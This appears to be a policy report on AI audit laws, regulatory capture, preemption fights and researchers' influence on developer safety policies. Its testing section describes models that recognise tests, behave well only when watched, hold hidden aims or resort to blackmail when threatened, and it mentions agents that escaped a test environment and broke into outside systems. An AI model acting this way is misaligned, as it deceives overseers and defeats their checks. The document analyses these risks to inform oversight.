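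### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the California Assembly records that legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that New York also dropped an audit requirement from its law.

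The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, but doesn't need a licence.

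The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which mostly means following its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could get a clean report. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do their jobs. That assessment could embarrass a company even if its framework is easy to comply with.

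The developer must show the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A lawyer could dispute whether "materials" include the model itself. To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. An auditor under those conditions could struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

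Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state, and officials who request the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The auditor may therefore know exactly what went wrong while the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the act, sees only a redacted passage and a description of why it was redacted.

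### California's registry and verifiers

California took a different route in September 2026. It passed two laws that regulate auditors, neither of which makes any developer hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system. The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a developer pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for removing organisations that have conflicts of interest, do poor work or misrepresent their findings.

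Under AB 1405, the agency will also set up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the rules that registered auditors must follow:

- They can't audit systems that they helped to design or run.
- They can't assign a person who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
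- They must state what they did not examine and where the company gave them too little access.
- They must keep the evidence for their findings for at least ten years.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company until 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company soon after. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

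Newsom has told the agency to work faster. It must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Developers don't have much legal reason to use the California system. SB 813 merely allows a court to consider an audit as evidence if someone sues over harm. Under an earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, and an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier.

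In November, Newsom's experts recommended mandatory testing by licensed auditors. They also asked the state to "consider" assigning those auditors to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own.

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who approves auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the act requires competence and independence |
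| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state designates verification organisations and registers auditors |
| California's November 2026 proposals | The developer, or possibly the state | The developer | The state grants licences and can revoke them |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the current arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed this idea.

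### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether such changes work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. With the regulator's help, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

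They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- other engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
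- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors invented or adjusted them.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

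Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how much plants differed from one another. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants got all of them together. So California could assign auditors and still see little improvement if nobody repeats their tests. Illinois has adopted none of the four changes. It forbids pay that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

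### A handful of clients

An auditor whose clients all pay equal fees loses 1% of its income when one leaves if it has 100 clients, and 20% if it has five. Auditors in frontier AI would have few clients, so the pressure to please them is probably stronger than it was in Gujarat, and having the state assign auditors would do more good by removing it. This benefit should carry over well from the experiment, even if California can find only three or four qualified auditors.

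The threat of losing a licence carries over less well. If the state licenses four auditors and then expels one, it loses a quarter of its capacity and may have to delay other audits. Everyone in the industry would know this, so the threat would be less credible. A small pool also makes purely random assignment wasteful, since hacking specialists might end up examining a company's protections against biological weapons. The state could instead rotate auditors among the companies they are competent to examine, but the official who sets the rota would then have some power to favour or punish a company.

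Even when the state assigns the auditor, developers can still influence it by hiring its best staff, or by slowing its access to records while formally cooperating. A plant in Gujarat had less to withhold, because an engineer with the right instrument could measure its chimney emissions.

The biggest difference from pollution monitoring is that two good teams can test the same AI model and reach different conclusions because one found a better way to prompt it. When two engineers get very different readings from the same chimney, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. A second AI team can still check whether the first ran the tests it reported, but it can't compare the result with a legal limit, because neither Illinois nor California has set one.

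### What a test can't show

Tests show how a model behaved while somebody was testing it. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the tester has proved that it can, but a model that fails might be incapable, or the tester might have asked in the wrong way.

Even a large number of clean tests leaves room for rare failures. When a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about

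3 / n

A model that passes 10,000 tests in a row could still fail on three of every 10,000 requests. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use, and resorted to blackmail when their goals were threatened. Test results therefore can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

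Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden aim. Let a be the chance that a model with such an aim passes the tests, and b the chance that a model without one passes. After a pass, the probability of a hidden aim is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one would pass the tests 99% of the time. If a model with a hidden aim would pass half the time, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate to about 5%. If it would recognise the tests and pass 99% of the time, the estimate stays at 10%, however expensive the tests were.

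For these reasons, Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws now depend on claims that behavioural tests can't support, such as that a model has no hidden aims or won't escape its developer's control. They compared the access needed to check claims under 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access outside testers normally get. In the seven they discuss most closely, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, checking at least some of the claims required deeper access than testers had.

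The researchers who made the comparison acknowledge that it is partly a matter of judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 texts against the original law. SB 53, one of the four, requires a company to describe and summarise its risk assessments, but not to prove that its model has no hidden aims. If a company concludes in its summary that the risk of losing control is low, readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

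Researchers hope to get better evidence by looking inside the model. One method uses a probe, a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that low rate of false alarms would make probes awkward to use at scale if deception were rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers.

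Outside auditors rarely have the access they need to run probes. Seth and Sankarapu propose letting auditors run them inside sealed computing systems that protect the developer's secrets. They think this is feasible now for models with up to about 70 billion weights, but not yet for the full set of checks on the largest models. They want developers to try it voluntarily before any law requires it. Even if auditors had access, a developer could train its model to satisfy a known probe, just as it could for a known test.

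### Checking the company as well as the model

Many useful claims are about a company's conduct, which an auditor can check without knowing a model's goals. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with OpenAI's records could have established which safeguards were running on the release date and the results of the autonomy tests. A court would still have had to decide what the framework's wording required.

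Before the July attack, an auditor could have tried to reach the internet from inside OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environment. Finding a way out would have been enough reason to stop the test, whatever the agents were likely to do. Auditors can check other safeguards by acting as a hostile model would and seeing whether the monitoring catches them.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | How conclusive the result would be |
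|---|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it promised | Compare dated logs with what it published, and interview staff | Strong, if the records are complete |
| The company can shut a model down | Watch an unannounced drill | Strong for ordinary failures, weaker if the model resists |
| Thieves can't easily take the model's weights | Attempt a break-in and review who has access | Fairly strong, but only for the methods tried |
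| The model has a dangerous ability | Repeat the test | Strong |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Have several skilled teams try to draw it out | Moderate, and weaker as new techniques appear |
| The model has no hidden aims | Combine tests with measurements of its internal activity | Weak at present |

Audits of conduct also have a weakness, since a company can keep perfect records of a useless test. O'Shaughnessy warned Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because a law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. His group's guidelines recommend that auditors also examine incentives inside the company. For example, an auditor might ask whether the manager who decides whether a model is safe enough also earns a bonus for releasing it on time.

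Legislators could act on the stronger rows of the table now by requiring auditors to verify logs, attempt break-ins, watch shutdown drills and give the attorney general the unredacted results. They have much less reason to ask an auditor to certify that a model is safe. Nobody can yet support such a certificate with adequate evidence, but a developer could still use it in court or in its advertising as evidence of safety.

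## Whether the industry shapes the rules meant to bind it

Legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Critics often call such concessions regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains so much influence over its own regulation that the rules serve it instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the best-known case for the idea in 1971. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and have it designed mainly for their own benefit.

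People who accuse AI developers of regulatory capture can mean different things. Some mean that companies weaken rules. If they are right, the duties that would cost companies most should disappear between a bill's first draft and the final law, and the remaining duties should resemble what the companies already do.

Others argue that large companies welcome rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. If large developers have this motive, we would expect them to support expensive rules and oppose exemptions for small companies.

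The companies explain their influence more favorably, saying that lawmakers need knowledge only developers have. If this explains their influence, their advice should correct technical mistakes, make some rules stricter, and persuade experts who have nothing to gain.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried twice to pass a law on catastrophic risk, so the two bills can be compared. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the vetoed bill and the July 2025 version of its successor. Newsom signed the final version two months later.

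| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release or use if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Developers explain why they released a risky model | Developers summarise their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Developers say whether they can | No duty to be able to |
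| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | The attorney general | The Office of Emergency Services takes reports; the attorney general sues |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The expert group he then convened recommended disclosure, which explains some of the difference between the two bills. Its advice doesn't explain why SB 53 lost its audits, because the group also recommended outside assessments and the committee had added the audits for that reason. Their removal is therefore good evidence that companies weaken rules.

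The July 2025 text also required a developer to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property", but the enacted law leaves out property. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, since a break-in costs the victim money even when nobody gets hurt. The July text also covered any theft of model weights, while the enacted law covers only thefts that lead to death or injury. Companies would also have had to publish their risk assessments of in-house models, which they now send to the state in confidence.

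The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that wanted it amended. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies had an interest in each cut, but that doesn't prove they caused all of them. For example, officials may have kept the in-house assessments confidential for security reasons. One change went against the industry, since the final law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the July text.

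The revenue threshold is evidence against the idea that large developers used SB 53 to burden small ones. It rose from nothing to $500 million, which spares almost every start-up. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued for lighter requirements on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Anthropic's part is harder to classify. In July 2024 it asked legislators to stop the state from suing developers under SB 1047 before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned new agency. The next month legislators narrowed the power to sue and replaced the agency with a smaller board. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI still opposed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's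 *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. By then the bill mostly required things Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, five weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen the act. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the team wanted developers to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for signs that the models were breaking into computers or reaching confidential data. The team also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

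Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because newer companies would struggle to pay for the required staff and technology. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway. SB 53's heavier duties currently begin at $500 million in revenue, so the moat would be small unless California extended the new duties to smaller companies, as Kimura assumes it eventually might.

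OpenAI had a more immediate reason to want its large rivals covered. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". As in the invented two-developer game, a careful company does better when a law makes its rival careful too. So OpenAI could have asked for the law purely out of self-interest and still have made everyone safer.

OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. California's attorney general was already looking into the attack, and a company that asks for regulation looks more responsible than one that fights it. But OpenAI was also speaking from experience, since it had failed to notice what its agents were doing. Legislators might have taken longer to see the need for monitoring without a company's account of its own failure.

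The best test of OpenAI's sincerity will be how it responds to a bill with deadlines and penalties, because a general idea is easy to support before anyone has put it into legal language.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft of the AEGIS Act, a bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill puts into legal text the policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers a company with very large models if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. California's experts later recommended a similar spending test.

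The bill would require covered companies to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

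CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how the government could then stop a model:

- There must be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could order one. The bill forbids every other federal agency or official to suspend a model.

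Suppose an evaluator found that a model was about to attack hospital networks and would probably cause $400 million in damage without seriously injuring anyone. The judge could not use this power to stop it.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and victims could still sue under ordinary liability law.

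Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave people less protected than they already were. Mowshowitz quotes his objections at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin was angriest about two provisions that reinforce each other. One appeared to stop states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so only the federal government could. The other made it very hard for the federal government to do so. The department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, but the text listed no considerations in favor of suspension. A month later, California's experts recommended a state shutdown power, which this draft would apparently have blocked.

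Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and noting that no other leading developer had proposed as much. He also preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the same subject. But he criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators, since they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome reviews. The draft also has developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

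Bullock also gave the best defence of the high bar for a shutdown, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a low one. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced its best models offline in June. The same history gives Anthropic a strong commercial interest in limiting the shutdown power, so we can't tell from its support for a high bar whether it was more concerned about abuse or about its own business.

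Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that the bar still "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He pointed out that, under the draft, a court could halt a model used only in-house and developers would have to report break-ins to outside systems. SB 53 includes neither provision. He said Anthropic would revise the text to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut models down.

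He also gave a political reason for overriding state laws, saying that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states free to regulate. That may be true, but in June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business ahead of its safety concerns.

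Six weeks later, in an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei asked for considerably more. He proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, the same access for evaluators as for employees, and a power to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. He now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under his proposal, companies that complied would still be liable for harm.

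The criticism probably contributed to this change, since Cimino had promised revisions before the elections. Democrats' victory in November also made a weak federal bill less likely to pass, so Anthropic had less to gain from defending one. Some lawmakers think the new position is still too lenient. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people can't control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

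Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own. One would expect this gap from a company willing to accept a long delay if its rivals had to as well. He also calls for tighter limits on China's access to chips, which would protect Anthropic's lead as well as allow more time for safety work.

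### The fight over preemption

Preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, has become the main goal of companies that want less regulation. If Congress preempts state law and puts little in its place, these companies can avoid California's SB 53 without persuading the state to repeal it.

Their first big attempt failed. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

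Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. SB 53 still remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists two further moves: a White House plan in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and a Federal Trade Commission proposal in July stating that some state laws conflict with federal regulation.

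This pressure may have worked in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is only indirect evidence about rules on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

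Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft, but would give federal officials more power to write rules and halt dangerous models.

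Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about expertise and jurisdiction. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026), two lawyers argue that Congress should control AI because it is so central to national security and foreign relations. The industry's main argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

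Opponents of federal preemption worry that it would leave states unable to respond for years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at a debate on 1 December (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but wants states to keep control over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

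On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, so that the act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Companies would get much less of what they want, because they would still face different rules in different states. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

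Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means winning over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everybody votes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks this should produce light regulation (Londono (2026), *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). It could also produce no law, which would leave SB 53 in force.

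### What the political money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the November 2026 elections, and people from the industry provided much of the money for both. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
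| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal filings up to late October and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where a party chooses its candidate.

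Of that sum, $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, Public First spent considerably more in his favour, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Other politicians could have concluded from his defeat that regulating AI was dangerous for their careers. But it also angered advocates and OpenAI's staff, and Brockman backed out of giving the network a second $25 million. Meta also withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics.

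Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Even a win could disappoint the donors, as when the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

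The effect of this money is hard to separate from the public's mood. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and Democrats won widely, partly for other reasons. The money may have more effect between elections, since a group needs only 41 senators or the president to block a bill.

Anthropic and Amodei have funded support for stricter rules than OpenAI's president wanted, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an industry buying weak rules. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Amodei gave $1 million himself. But a company that pays to promote regulation still hopes to influence its content, and the AEGIS draft shows that Anthropic's idea of a strong law can differ a lot from that of its allies.

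### People who change employers

Policy experts also move between research groups, government and the companies. Ziosi and colleagues disclose such moves in *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on how California should carry out SB 53. Of its 18 writers and advisers, six changed employers during or after their work on it. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Ball is at OpenAI. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, and one went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Mark Ghilarducci, one of the report's advisers, used to run that office.

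These moves show that the people who write the rules, carry them out and work under them know one another well, but not that a developer changed a recommendation. Few people understand both AI and regulation, so the same people would appear in all three groups even if everyone were independent. A company may also hire someone because it already agrees with them. The report also recommends stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting, which would give developers more work.

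A writer who hopes for a job at Anthropic might still soften a sentence without being asked, just as some evaluators do to keep their access. Detecting this would require dated drafts, the dates when job talks began, and a comparison with advice from colleagues who never joined a developer. California could ask future advisers to disclose job talks while they are still writing. Banning such moves altogether would also keep people like Chen out of the state office that most needs them.

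## What researchers outside the companies have changed

Evaluators, professors and campaigners can't fine a developer or take its products off the market. They can design methods, sign public letters and advise governments. It is easy to overestimate what this achieves, because a researcher who has argued for a safeguard will tend to see its adoption as a success, even if the company had planned it anyway. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

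- Order: the researchers asked before the company acted.
- Match: the company did the specific thing they asked for.
- Cost: the company gave up money, time or freedom to do it.
- Duration: the company kept doing it once it became inconvenient.

A change that passes all four tests could still have another cause, such as an accident or a worried customer. It helps if the company says in writing where the idea came from.

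### If-then commitments

Anthropic adopted the if-then commitment from researchers outside the company. In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, was studying whether language models could acquire money and copy themselves to other computers. With Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, the team proposed that each developer decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing protections.

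METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer could not deploy the model, even internally, unless it could stop users from getting that help. If it couldn't protect the model's weights from theft, it would have to stop building models with such abilities until its security improved.

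ARC Evals published this on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its first policy. But Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy, and the policy describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" one that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Companies seldom give away credit they could keep, so this is good evidence that ARC Evals had the idea first.

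But the proposal came partly from people with ties to AI companies. Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI before founding the centre. In May 2023 he had also co-written a paper, led by a Google DeepMind researcher, on testing models for extreme risks. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, helped ARC Evals word the proposal and privately encouraged companies to adopt such policies. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works on the company's policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

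The idea then spread from one company's policy to law in two years. The table draws on texts quoted in Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and in METR's later comparison of frameworks.

| Date | Text | Which parts of the idea it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Rising safety levels, and a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
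| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Four grades of risk; after safeguards, no release above "medium" and no further development above "high" |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Named danger levels, but the company chooses safeguards case by case |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Thresholds for intolerable risk; in the extreme, no development or release |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached |
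| September 2025 | SB 53 | Large developers describe their own thresholds and safeguards |

The top rows of the table match the original proposal closely, but the bottom rows match it less well. ARC Evals wanted developers to stop when their protections fell short, whereas SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

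The policies imposed little burden at first. In 2023, Anthropic assured customers that its policy would not change current uses of its models or make its products less available. The policy began to burden the company in May 2025, when it released its first model with filters to block questions about weapons. Anthropic dropped the most demanding part, the promise to pause, after 29 months, without having had to keep it.

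ARC Evals had expected that competition might make such a promise hard to keep. It suggested letting a developer continue if rivals were racing ahead, but only after the developer had tried every alternative, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a milder version of this requirement, a report that the company's board must approve.

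Some campaigners thought from the start that the method would do harm by making voluntary promises look like an adequate substitute for law. *Taking control* (2023), written for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, argued that responsible scaling would let companies go on racing. ARC Evals edited its page in October 2023 after readers raised similar worries, and the page now states that voluntary commitments will not be enough. According to Tech Monitor, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

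Karnofsky agreed, writing in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped that companies would try out the method and that governments could write it into law perhaps two years later. California passed SB 53 after one year, so in this respect the critics' fear has not come true. But nobody had yet shown which thresholds work, which is partly why the law doesn't set any.

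In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked companies to make if-then commitments and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Many companies have made the commitments, but no large developer has reported spending close to a third.

### Three public appeals

Researchers have also signed short public statements. The best known are two from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index, and one from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

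| Appeal | Demand | Signatories | What developers did in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; if they won't, governments impose a moratorium | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | None announced a pause; Google and Anthropic released models that they said outperformed GPT-4 |
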